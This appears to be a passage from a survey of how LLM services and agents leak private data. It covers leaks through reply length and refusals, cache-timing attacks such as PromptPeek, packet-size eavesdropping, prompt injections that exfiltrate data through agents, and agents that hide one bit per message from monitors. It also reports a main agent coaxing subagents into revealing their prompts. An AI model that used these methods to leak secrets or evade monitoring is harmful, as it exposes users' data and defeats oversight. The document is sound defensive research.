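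The paper's claim that more capable models leak more is weaker. It rests partly on a correlation between eight models' leaderboard ratings and how varied their digits are, and removing either of two particular models makes that correlation statistically insignificant. Better evidence comes from following one open model, OLMo 3, through its training. The uncertainty left about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before the model learned to follow instructions to 1.37 bits at the end. However, the earlier version had already leaked more than half of the 6.64 bits in a two-digit number, and obedience to a confidentiality instruction can hardly explain that.

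### Length, style and subject

A more realistic test used 178 requests that real users had sent to chatbots, with a one-digit secret in the system prompt. Fairoze and colleagues built separate decoders that guessed the secret from the reply's length, 22 features of its style, or its embedding, which captures meaning. They first deleted every digit from the replies so that the secret could not appear in them. The table gives the percentage of secrets each decoder identified, where chance is 10%. For comparison, the first column shows a decoder that only counts digits. Two models are missing because xAI retired them before this test.

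| Model | Digit counts | Length, digits removed | Style, digits removed | Meaning, digits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29 | 71 | 33 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 58 | 36 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 51 | 33 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 55 | 38 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19 | 41 | 11 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 11 | 26 | 20 | 20 |

Decoders trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. The pattern also differs between models even though all of them received the same requests, which suggests that the signal comes from the models and not from a quirk of the requests. Nobody has yet explained how avoiding the digit 7 would change the length of a reply with no numbers in it. The test was small, with 80 trials per model and only ten possible secrets, all of which the decoders had seen in training.

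The third experiment replaced numbers with the personal memories an assistant keeps about its user. For each trial, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection from 15 memories and a routine writing task. Their decoder had to identify which memories were in the context. In one example, Opus wrote an email explaining changes in the user's productivity at work. The email mentioned four days of leave for a court case, which was one of the memories. The decoder also detected a memory that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email did not mention.

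The decoder detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. If each memory is equally likely to be present or absent, about two in three of its positive reports are correct, so a single email leaks some evidence about the memories, but only weak evidence. A language model that looked only for stated facts detected 8%, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. The trained decoder detected 14% when its threshold was adjusted to give the same false alarm rate. The experiment covered one fictional user, and the decoder needed the list of possible memories in advance.

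A separate experiment used prompt injection to make agents deliberately encode a nine-digit number in their replies, and it often succeeded.

The attack is cheap to prepare when the secret is short. Collecting the replies to train a decoder for two-digit secrets cost between $3 and $523, depending on the model. The most thorough attack on eight-digit secrets cost up to $33,000. An attacker pays this once per model and can then use the decoder on anyone whose assistant runs on that model. The training queries go to the public service, so the victim can't see them.

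The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is and the instruction singles out a particular value for protection. Social Security numbers and PINs meet the first condition. Developers create the second when they name a field and tell the model never to reveal it.

### Refusals

A refusal can also leak a fact. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant whether each of ten colleagues has made a complaint. If the assistant answers "no" for nine of them and says it can't discuss the tenth, the employee has learned who complained.

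Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence:

odds after a refusal = odds before × P(refusal | fact present) / P(refusal | fact absent)

Suppose 10% of employees have complained, and the assistant always refuses when there is a complaint but only 5% of the time when there isn't. A refusal then multiplies the odds of a complaint by 20, from 1:9 to 20:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 69%. If the assistant refuses only when there is a complaint, a single refusal proves that there is one.

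The wording of a reply can reveal whether a model has hidden information. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* points out that an attacker may learn this from whether the model says "I cannot provide that information" or "I don't know." In tests by Fairoze and colleagues, some models denied having a secret code when asked directly, while others acknowledged having confidential instructions but declined to share them.

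A developer can remove the signal by making the assistant refuse in the same words, and equally often, whether or not the fact is present. This is compatible with the rule that a model may withhold information but not lie about it. It makes the assistant less useful, though, because the assistant must decline to discuss complaints even for the great majority of employees who never made one. The refusal rule also has to cover the whole subject in advance, because if the model becomes careful only after finding a complaint in its context, its caution again depends on whether there is one.

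### How many questions does a secret take?

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks* gives a lower bound of H(S)/ℓ on the number of questions needed, where H(S) is the secret's size in bits and ℓ is the most an answer leaks on average.

A secret that is one of 1,024 equally likely values has entropy H(S) = log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A truthful yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, so by the bound an attacker needs at least 10 questions to identify the secret. Ten are enough if each question asks whether the secret is in one half of the remaining values. The candidates fall from 1,024 to 512, then 256, and after ten answers one is left.

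Now suppose that each answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The most it can carry is

1 − [0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8)] = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits

and 10 / 0.278 ≈ 36. Reliable identification therefore takes at least about 36 questions. A simple attacker needs many more. Asking each of the ten questions 15 times and taking the majority answer requires 150 questions and finds the secret about 96% of the time. Better-chosen questions can bring the number down towards 36, but no strategy can do much better than that and stay reliable.

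Wrong answers therefore slow an attacker down without stopping them. The delay may also be unpredictable, because repeating a question doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, while an attacker who can persuade the model to answer truthfully avoids the errors altogether. The nine-digit project code in one of the paper's scenarios holds 30 bits, so recovering it would take at least 30 truthful answers, or 108 at the same error rate, which a patient person could collect in an afternoon.

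The bound is also hard to use as a guarantee. A defender who wants to allow, say, 20 questions must be sure that no answer leaks more than ℓ bits. Experiments with decoders can't establish this, because a better decoder may extract more than the best one so far. A yes/no answer can leak at most one bit, but a free-form paragraph can leak far more.

### Private information in an agent's messages

The same inference is possible when the answers go to another program. For example, a personal assistant on someone's laptop might hand a routine job to a cloud agent that reads the assistant's messages but should not have access to the contents of the owner's files. A company could monitor the connection to check that the messages look normal.

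Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, prove that a monitor that sees only an agent's messages can miss a leak completely, even if it knows exactly how often an honest agent sends each message. Suppose an agent sends one of 16 routing codes for an incident, along with a detail that has two equally common versions and doesn't affect the routing. An honest agent picks the version at random, while a compromised one picks it according to a private yes/no fact that is true half the time. The two agents send any given message equally often, but only the compromised one leaks the fact, which is a full bit of information. To tell them apart, the monitor would have to know which private record each message was based on, and showing it the records would disclose the information it is supposed to protect.

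A monitor that sees only messages can place the size of the leak between zero and the maximum that the message frequencies allow. If it also checks that the right messages go with each task, this range shrinks to a single value only when, for every task, either the message or the remaining private information is completely fixed.

In an experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a manipulated agent leaked one private bit per round through its choice among ordinary messages that it could have sent anyway. A receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The agent still routed 98.6% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.9% for the honest version, and general-purpose monitors could not distinguish the two. A monitor that knew the exact selection rule did somewhat better than chance on single messages, and 97% of the time it ranked a batch of 16 messages from the manipulated agent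 as more suspicious than an honest batch. The same monitor performed close to chance against a second manipulated agent, designed to preserve the normal message frequencies, while the receiver still recovered the bit in 97.7% of rounds.

These agents leaked on purpose, whereas the models in Fairoze and colleagues' number tests had received only routine tasks, but the two problems are connected. Pandey and colleagues show that, in a balanced case, the first kind of manipulation changes the message frequencies in proportion to how much an honest agent's messages already depend on the private fact. Tampering is therefore harder to notice when the honest agent's messages reveal little about that fact.

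Restricting messages works better than monitoring them. Software can replace each message with its routing code in a standard form, which removes the optional detail without changing the receiver's decisions. A compromised agent can still signal by sending a wrong code, but the leak about a yes/no fact whose two answers are equally likely is at most twice the rate of routing errors. In the experiment, this limit was 0.028 bits per message.

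## What do response times, message lengths and shared caches reveal?

Replacing an agent's message with a standard code stops its wording from revealing anything, but the message still has an arrival time and a size. A chatbot's replies do too, so co-tenants (other customers on the same servers) and network eavesdroppers can measure timing or size even though they can't read the text.

### Why a repeated prompt runs faster

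Before a model writes the first token of a reply, the server has to process the whole prompt. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the attention mechanism uses when it processes later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it. If two prompts start with the same 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, so the server can store them in a prefix cache after the first request and reuse them for the second.

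vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, divides each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens. It computes an identifier for each block from its tokens and the previous block's identifier, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, report that providers keep stored results for between about five minutes and 24 hours. On the graphics processor they tested, a hit (a match with stored results) saved 68 ms for 1,024 tokens and about 300 ms for 4,096.

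Anyone whose requests use the same cache can test a guess by sending the guessed text, asking for a one-token reply, and timing the response. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same start, but it doesn't identify the sender.

As Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling*, such a test could show whether a supposedly leaked system prompt is really in use. The model has no part in the test, so an invented prompt can't pass just by sounding plausible. But the text must match from the first token, which rules out the paraphrases that most extraction attacks return. Repeating the test is also unreliable, because the first attempt stores the text in the cache, where later attempts will find it. If the leaked prompt is already public, other curious people may have stored it too.

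### The 2024 audit

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. In the main test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters. They collected 250 response times this way and 250 more for new random prompts, then used a statistical test to check whether responses to the matching prompts were faster. To avoid false positives, they set the significance threshold at one in a hundred million.

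Researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the sharing affected a model that turns text into embedding vectors. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as documented.

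A single response time separated cache hits from misses with an average precision of 0.70 to 1.00, where guessing would score about 0.5. Precision was fairly stable for prompts above roughly 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance for very short ones. A provider could still have a cache when tests found no difference in timing. Gu and colleagues could not detect DeepSeek's cache hits from timing, even though its responses included the number of tokens read from the cache.

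Gu and colleagues also failed to recover unknown prompts one token at a time. They could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and because the match has to be exact, one wrong guess makes every later guess fail. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, since the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) had used timing to infer system prompts and other users' prompts, but Gu and colleagues thought such attacks were unlikely to work in practice. The earlier experiments ran without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements, and needed over 200 measurements per token.

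### PromptPeek: reading the order of replies

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of noisy timing by using the order in which replies arrive. Its attack, PromptPeek, targets SGLang, another open-source serving program, when it uses a rule called longest prefix match. Under this rule, the server first handles the waiting requests that share the most tokens with the cache.

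Suppose a victim's prompt starts "You are a tax adviser" and the attacker has already recovered "You are a". To find the next word, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely next tokens, such as "helpful", "teacher" and "tax".
2. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests ending in an unlikely token, such as "You are a %". These keep the server busy, so later requests have to wait.
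3. The attacker sends one request for each candidate, followed by a second group of dummies.
4. The dummies match four cached tokens, because the server has already processed "You are a %". The request ending in "tax" also matches four, thanks to the victim's prompt, but the wrong candidates match only three.
5. The server therefore answers the correct candidate before the second group of dummies and the wrong candidates after it.

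Wu and colleagues tested this on their own server, running a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. They report that an attacker with no background knowledge succeeded 95% of the time on average, counting partial recoveries. The attacker recovered the full prompt 66% of the time, averaged over their three collections of prompts. They also tested an attacker who knows the user's input and the model's output and wants only the fixed instructions that a service adds, which is close to stealing a system prompt.

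| Type of prompt | Whole prompt fully recovered | Guesses per prompt | Fixed instructions fully recovered | Guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with blanks, from a prompt marketplace | 31% | 4,843 | 57% | 4,641 |
| Role-playing prompts | 78% | 1,502 | 98% | 1,687 |
| Short instructions | 90% | 2,183 | 99.5% | 1,298 |

These counts leave out the dummies. Each group of dummies must be larger than the number of requests the server processes at once, which was 16 in these tests. An attacker who tries one candidate at a time needs at least 34 dummies per guess, or about 74,000 for a typical short instruction. Testing many candidates together reduces the number of dummies but can waste guesses.

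More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses to recover, while unusual names could take thousands. The "Frank" in "Frankish Kingdom" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Personal details can be easy to recover if the attacker knows the surrounding template. In one case, 60 guesses revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height.

PromptPeek remained effective with up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. With more users, the average length of the recovered text fell because new requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory. The attack also relies on a change in the order in which requests are handled. According to Sun and Xiao, SGLang and the other mainstream serving programs now handle requests in order of arrival by default, so this change would not occur.

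### Isolation in 2026

At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues told them about the audit, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations. By 2026, OpenAI was separating caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, for customers who use its API directly, but only by organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Fireworks also isolates customers' caches, citing timing attacks as a reason. It is less clear whether the other providers that shared caches in 2024 still do.

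This isolation protects OpenAI's customers from one another, but a company that resells access can undo it. Resellers such as OpenRouter often send many customers' requests to a provider under a single account, so the provider treats those customers as one and lets them share a cache.

Sun and colleagues tested for this mostly by checking the number of cached input tokens that many APIs report in each response, which is more precise than timing. Their basic test uses two accounts and four requests. Alice sends a long random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated text. If the counts show reuse only for the second and third requests, Bob has read a cache entry that Alice created. Alice's repeat confirms that the cache was working, and Bob's unrelated text confirms that the provider doesn't report reuse for every request.

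On OpenRouter, the researchers found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested, which carried 33.7% of the token volume studied. They also tested five open-source relay programs with OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer separate provider credentials by default, and all five exposed one customer's cache to another when customers shared a credential. On one live route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive positions of a 16-bit secret they had planted. Each position held only two bits, equivalent to a choice among four options, so recovering ordinary text would be much harder.

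A relay can fix this by inserting a different marker for each customer, so that different customers' prompts no longer match. Putting the marker first would prevent customers from sharing any stored results, so Sun and colleagues put it after the public part of the prompt, such as a coding agent's standard instructions and tool definitions. Customers still share the stored results for that part, but not for the private text after the marker. In a simulation with 5,713 requests, this raised costs by only 1.7–2.5%.

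Full isolation can slow responses more. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that giving each user a separate cache increased the time to the first token by 2.3–8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3–38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model. In one collection of real chats, only 7% of the material could be reused within a user's own requests, compared with 25% between users. Gu and colleagues had expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits of caching, because they thought different people rarely send the same long text.

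These figures probably overstate what a commercial provider loses by isolating accounts. The text customers repeat most often is a product's system prompt, and all of that product's users normally reach the provider through the developer's account, so the developer keeps the savings from caching that prompt. But users of the same product may still be able to test guesses about each other's messages.

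### Can a provider share a cache and hide the hits?

*CachePrune* (2026) argues that ending all sharing between users removes most of the efficiency gain, and proposes sharing only cache entries that don't contain sensitive information. But even harmless text can reveal something by being in use. For example, the fact that somebody's assistant has just retrieved a public article about a disease may be secret. Sun and Xiao built a question-answering system over 48 Wikipedia articles and tried to determine which of four passages it had retrieved for a user. They were right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half load, compared with 25% for guessing, though they assumed the attacker knew when the user asked the question.

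Gu and colleagues suggested delaying each cache hit until it takes as long as a miss. Users would lose the faster replies, but the provider would still save computing time. Sun and Xiao show that the delay doesn't work, because the saved computing time goes to the next requests in the queue.

Serving programs process tokens in steps, each with a limit such as 2,048 tokens, and start the next step as soon as the last one ends. If a request skips 1,024 tokens because of a cache hit, everything behind it in the queue moves forward by 1,024 tokens. In one experiment, all 16 requests behind such a hit finished 68 to 69 ms earlier. Delaying the reply to the request that hit the cache would not have changed their timing.

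An attacker can therefore send a guess between two groups of short "listener" requests and ignore the reply to the guess. The server replies together to listeners it handles in the same step, so the attacker can count the steps. If the guess was in the cache, the listeners sent after it finish in an earlier step.

Sun and Xiao measured the attacker's advantage, which is the chance that the attacker says "cached" when the text is cached, minus the chance of saying so when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. They tested the attack on their own server with recorded traffic from a real service. At up to half the server's capacity, one attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Each attempt took 20 to 176 requests. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, largely because the server had already deleted some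 of the victims' text from its cache. With four servers, the advantage was 0.60 to 0.71 for texts of 1,024 tokens, even when the system sent matching requests to the same server.

Those results are for a text the attacker already has, and Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service. Even a low rate of false alarms can make positive results unreliable if most guesses are wrong. By their conservative estimate, a positive result is at least 62% likely to be correct if one guess in 100 is in the cache, but at least 14% likely if only one in 1,000 is.

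### Why small random delays fail

Another defence is to delay every response by a random amount. One published proposal uses noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms. Even if a cache hit changes the timing by only 10 ms, an attacker can still detect it by averaging many measurements, because the random variation mostly cancels out and the shift remains.

If the attacker compares the average time of k listeners before the guess with the average of k listeners after it, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of

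σ × √(2/k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added delay. For σ = 20 ms and a shift of 10 ms, Sun and Xiao's formula gives these results on a server with otherwise steady timing:

| Listeners in each group | Remaining noise | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 ms | 0.14 |
| 16 | 7 ms | 0.52 |
| 100 | 3 ms | 0.92 |

If an attacker used 100 times as many listeners, the provider would have to add ten times as much noise to cancel out the effect. Averaging used to be difficult in cache attacks because a repeated guess hits the copy that the attacker's first guess left in the cache. Listeners avoid this problem because one hit shifts the timing of all of them at once, so the attacker can average across them without repeating the guess.

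In the experiments, 20 ms of noise left an advantage of 0.67 for a 256-token hit and at least 0.98 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more. To reduce the advantage to 0.1, Sun and Xiao had to add random delays averaging 9 to 16 times the shift, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. These delays would be far longer than the time the cache saves.

More elaborate defences face a general limit, because if customers get faster replies from text that other people sent, an attacker with an ordinary account can notice the speedup too. Sun and Xiao prove that the amount of leakage a provider allows limits how much a customer can benefit from other accounts' text. To allow no leakage, the provider would have to hold every response until the time it would have finished without sharing. Sharing might then save the provider electricity, but it couldn't make anyone's replies faster. Separate caches are simpler,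 and the main difficulty is deciding whom to separate, since the provider sees accounts and not the people behind them.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it. An eavesdropper on a Wi-Fi network or at an internet provider can therefore work out the length of every token from the sizes of the encrypted packets, without an account on the chatbot.

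Suppose the reply is "You may have diabetes" and each word is one token, whose length includes any space before it. The eavesdropper sees the lengths 3, 4, 5 and 9. "You can keep receipts" has the same lengths, so these four numbers alone can't identify the sentence. But a long reply provides hundreds of lengths, and the eavesdropper can use a language model to find the wording most likely to fit them all.

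Weiss and colleagues tested this attack on commercial assistants in 2024. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted models, they reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%. The topic is easier to infer because many different reconstructions of a medical answer would still be recognisably medical. It may also be the most sensitive part for someone asking about an illness or a lawsuit. Whisper Leak, a 2025 attack, tries to infer only the topic, using the sizes of packets and the intervals between them.

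In both results, the packets contain the reply, so the eavesdropper learns about a system prompt or private files only as far as the reply reflects them.

Speculative decoding adds another signal. To speed up a large model, the server has a smaller, faster model draft several tokens, which the large model checks together. The server can send the drafted tokens at once if they are all right, but if the first is wrong, it has to discard the rest. Predictable passages therefore arrive in bursts and surprising ones more slowly. Gu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Carlini and Nasr and by Wei and colleagues, that used delays between packets to recover responses more successfully. A provider can remove this signal by turning off speculative decoding, but replies will take longer. The timing of an agent's tool calls can leak information in a similar way.

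Padding hides the lengths of individual tokens. If the server pads each of the four packets above to 16 characters, the eavesdropper sees four packets of equal length, and the server sends 64 characters instead of 21. This roughly triples the traffic, but the absolute increase is small because text uses little bandwidth. Padding doesn't hide the number of packets or the time between them.

Batching, which means sending several tokens together, hides more. If all four words share one packet, the eavesdropper learns only that they total 21 characters. Users wait longer for text to appear, but at 50 tokens per second, groups of ten would arrive every fifth of a second, which most people would tolerate. Sending the complete reply at once removes all the intervals within it, but people couldn't start reading until the whole reply was ready.

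The reply's total length would still be visible, and Fairoze and colleagues showed that length alone can reveal a one-digit secret. They measured the text directly, but an eavesdropper could estimate its length from the size of the encrypted reply.

Padding replies so that their lengths round up to a fixed multiple limits how much those lengths can reveal. If replies can be 1 to 4,096 characters long, the length of each can reveal up to log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Padding each reply to the next multiple of 512 characters leaves eight possible lengths, which can reveal at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and adds about 256 characters on average if all original lengths are equally common. An attacker who collects several copies of the same reply learns nothing more from their lengths, as they could with random padding, but each different reply can leak up to three more bits.

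### Attacks from the same machine

Some attacks need a program on the victim's computer, control of the server, or physical access. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) recovers a local model's replies by monitoring the processor's memory cache as software looks up the text for each token. The attacker's program needs no special privileges but must share a physical processor core with the victim's. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) recovers prompts and replies almost word for word from a virtual machine meant to be protected from its host. The attacker must control the host, and the model must run on software that skips inactive neurons. MoEcho, described in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), infers attributes of a prompt by detecting which of a model's specialised parts, called experts, are busy.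 Few deployments face these attacks, because customers of a hosted model can't normally run programs on its servers, and a company that controls the server can usually read the prompts anyway. People who run agents on their own computers are at greater risk, because any application they install could be the attacker. Turning off the processor feature that lets two programs share a core would stop the current form of the attack in *Detokenization Leaks*, but can reduce performance by 25–35%.

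Fu and colleagues studied models that compress part of the conversation into a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that changes with every token. They could still recover private facts and response rules from this state after the conversation had moved on to public subjects. Deleting a fact from the visible prompt therefore doesn't delete it from a state that the server continues to use. In one test, an attacker with an ordinary account on the server inferred a user's age from the power consumption of the whole graphics processor. The attacker also needed access to the user's session and repeated measurements to calibrate the attack, and the user profiles were synthetic. A remote customer has no access to the power readings or the state, and an operator can restrict who sees the readings.

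Sun and Xiao found one effect of such models that a remote customer could measure. When accounts share a cache, vLLM interrupts its processing of a new prompt at the point where another account's matching text ends, to store the recurrent state there. This makes the request 11 to 25 ms slower, even though it reuses nothing from the cache. A slow reply, rather than a fast one, therefore reveals that someone else has sent the same text. Giving each account its own cache would remove this signal too.

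## How does private data pass between the parts of an agent?

In Claude Code, a main agent talks to the user and assigns tasks to subagents, each with its own system prompt. Zheng and colleagues, who later built JustAsk, told the main agent that they wanted to compare its prompt with those of its subagents. It immediately recited its own prompt. The subagents refused its first requests for theirs, but the main agent persuaded them to reveal their prompts after the researchers told it to try an extraction strategy.

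The five extracted prompts total 6,973 tokens. (The paper's introduction gives this figure for the main agent alone, but the detailed results give 1,707 for that agent.) One subagent, which explores code, may not create, change or delete files. That rule limits the damage the subagent can do, but not what it can tell the main agent. Only training protected the subagents' instructions, and the request to reveal them came from the agent that normally assigns their work.

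This leak probably did little harm, since people can recover at least some of these prompts by decompiling the software. But agents also send each other their users' data. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested systems in which a coordinator assigns tasks to worker agents. They measured a leakage rate of 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs. They conclude that an audit of final outputs alone misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure appears to be the difference between the two rates in percentage points. If messages also leaked in every case where the final output did, such an audit would miss about 60% of the cases with a leak.

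Sending private data from one agent to another is most dangerous when the receiving agent also reads text from strangers, because that text may contain instructions to pass the data on.

### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and has tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages, but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, moves data between them. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

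1. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names it $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
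5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it call a tool. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of the pattern in which the privileged model also cannot look up the value behind a name. Willison allows one exception, where the controller can pass an answer to the privileged model after checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

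The pattern protects tools better than it protects data. If a user asks the assistant to answer an email using their private notes, the controller must give the quarantined model both the email and the notes. If another company runs that model, the notes have already left the user's control.

The answer can then expose the notes further. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, models an attack in which an email contains an instruction for the quarantined model to quote the notes in its reply. The plan then sends that reply, including the notes, to the email's author. This happens even though the quarantined model never calls a tool and the privileged model does exactly what the user asked. *Design Patterns* acknowledges a similar weakness in agents that write a complete program before they read any data. An injection in somebody's calendar can change the text of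 an email that the program sends, although it can't add a step to the program.

An answer that only the user sees can also leak private data. If it contains an image whose web address includes that data, the application sends the data to the image's server when it displays the image. Willison therefore says a model that might mix private data with untrusted text should not produce outbound links or images. He also warns that a summary could persuade the user to copy a block of encoded text into a website. He calls his own proposal "pretty bad", partly because a single programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model.

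A developer can reduce the exposure by giving the quarantined model only the data each query needs. To summarize an email, for example, the model needs only that email. Replying to an email using private notes is harder to protect, because the model needs both the notes and the email, which an attacker may have written.

### Leaks that copy nothing

A developer might search every outgoing message for text from the notes. That would not catch this program:

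```
if the notes mention a merger:
    send "1"
else:
    send "0"
```

Neither digit comes from the notes, but anyone who knows the program can tell from the message whether the notes mention a merger. This is an indirect flow, in which a secret affects which steps a program takes. Each such message reveals at most one bit, but a program with ten branches could send ten bits.

A program could leak private data even if all its messages had the same content. For example, it could send one message if the notes mention a merger and two if they don't. It could also choose which of two web pages to read based on the secret, and whoever runs the server would see which page it requested.

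An error or a denied request can reveal a secret too. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice has a private setting that determines whether her agent may use an internal logging tool. An injected instruction makes the agent try the tool. The attacker can't see the tool, so neither a successful call nor a silent refusal reveals anything. But if the refusal produces an error message that the attacker can read, the message reveals the setting.

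Software can defend against indirect flows by putting labels on data and treating whatever a program does inside a secret-dependent branch as secret. The steps that the program skips are harder to handle. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found this gap in CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that adds labels to the dual-LLM pattern. Their example adapts a classic one from computer security, and works roughly like this:

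```
rich = yes
poor = yes
if balance > threshold: poor = no
if poor: rich = no
if rich: send email
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets "poor" to no, and CaMeL labels "poor" secret because the change depended on the balance. The program then skips the line that would set "rich" to no. CaMeL raises a variable's label only in a branch that the program takes, so "rich" keeps its public label and the program sends the email. If the balance is below the threshold, the program sets "rich" to no and sends nothing. The attacker can tell the two cases apart, although CaMeL would have blocked the email if the program had tested the balance directly.

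Garby and colleagues found another leak in the software around CaMeL. Whether CaMeL blocks an action can depend on a secret, so a block can leak one bit of it. Most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of one bit per run. But CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels, so an attacker can get another bit from each attempt until they have the whole secret.

### An agent that never obeys

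Noninterference requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's data. This would prevent all these leaks, but it would also rule out useful agents, such as Dongol's example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the times when its user is free. The assistant's replies have to depend on the calendar, so it violates noninterference even when it does exactly what its user wants.

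Declassification, the deliberate release of some secret information under a rule, could permit those replies. But somebody has to write a rule for each task, and a general assistant may get a new kind of task every day. The rule also describes what the agent may release overall, not what extra information an injection causes it to release.

An agent can obey an injected instruction and still be secure. For example, if an attacker's email gets the calendar assistant to send the user's free times, the attacker learns only what they could have learned by asking for a meeting.

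Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that never obeys untrusted text. Both are plan-then-execute agents, in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. They run the same plan under the same monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call and each attempt to read untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use injection to distinguish two secrets, some input would also let the attacker distinguish them through the reference agent.

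Relative security comes from research on processors, which save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. The Spectre attack showed that these guesses can leak data. Researchers used relative security to compare such a processor with one that runs every instruction in order.

In symbols, let t be one complete run of an agent. Sec(t) is the secrets in that run, Act(t) is the attacker's input, and Obs(t) is what the attacker sees. Two runs leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if the attacker's input is the same in both but the attacker sees different things:

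leak(t₁, t₂, σ₁, σ₂) means that Sec(t₁) = σ₁, Sec(t₂) = σ₂, Act(t₁) = Act(t₂) and Obs(t₁) ≠ Obs(t₂)

The agent is relatively secure if, for all of its runs t₁ and t₂ and all secrets σ₁ and σ₂,

leak(t₁, t₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ there are reference runs u₁ and u₂ such that leak(u₁, u₂, σ₁, σ₂), corr(u₁, t₁) and corr(u₂, t₂)

Here corr(u, t) means that both runs start with the same data in memory and the same trusted inputs. The attacker's input must be the same in u₁ and u₂, but it can differ from the input in t₁ and t₂. The calendar assistant passes because the real agent's email can contain an injection while the reference agent's contains a polite meeting request, and both agents reveal the calendar.

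No one has to write a release policy, because the task limits what the agent may reveal. For example, if a developer can show that the reference agent reveals at most the calendar, the same limit holds for a relatively secure agent.

### From a leaky summary to a late reply

Dongol tests the definition on 25 small agents. In Leaky Summariser, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, though its plan never includes doing so. In the email, an attacker instructs the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's server, with the account number in the URL. Different account numbers produce different requests, so the attacker can distinguish between account numbers. The reference agent fetches nothing, whatever the email contains, so the real agent is not relatively secure.

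In Meeting Reply, the calendar assistant goes beyond its orders by obeying an injected instruction to send the calendar to someone who never asked for a meeting, but it is still relatively secure against that instruction. In Reset Code, the same agent also holds a password reset code from another task, and the injection tells it to include the code in its reply. No email could make the reference agent send the code, so this agent is not relatively secure. The model obeys the injection in both cases, but the verdicts differ because of what the attacker learns.

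Asking the user for approval helps only if the approval is specific. Suppose Alice must approve each reply before the agent sends it, but the monitor then allows any one message. An injected instruction can make the agent send her private data just after she approves. That uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply she approved.

In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text, and the monitor allows one message with that text. The injected message can now get through only if Alice's private data happens to be identical to the reply she approved. There are two cases:

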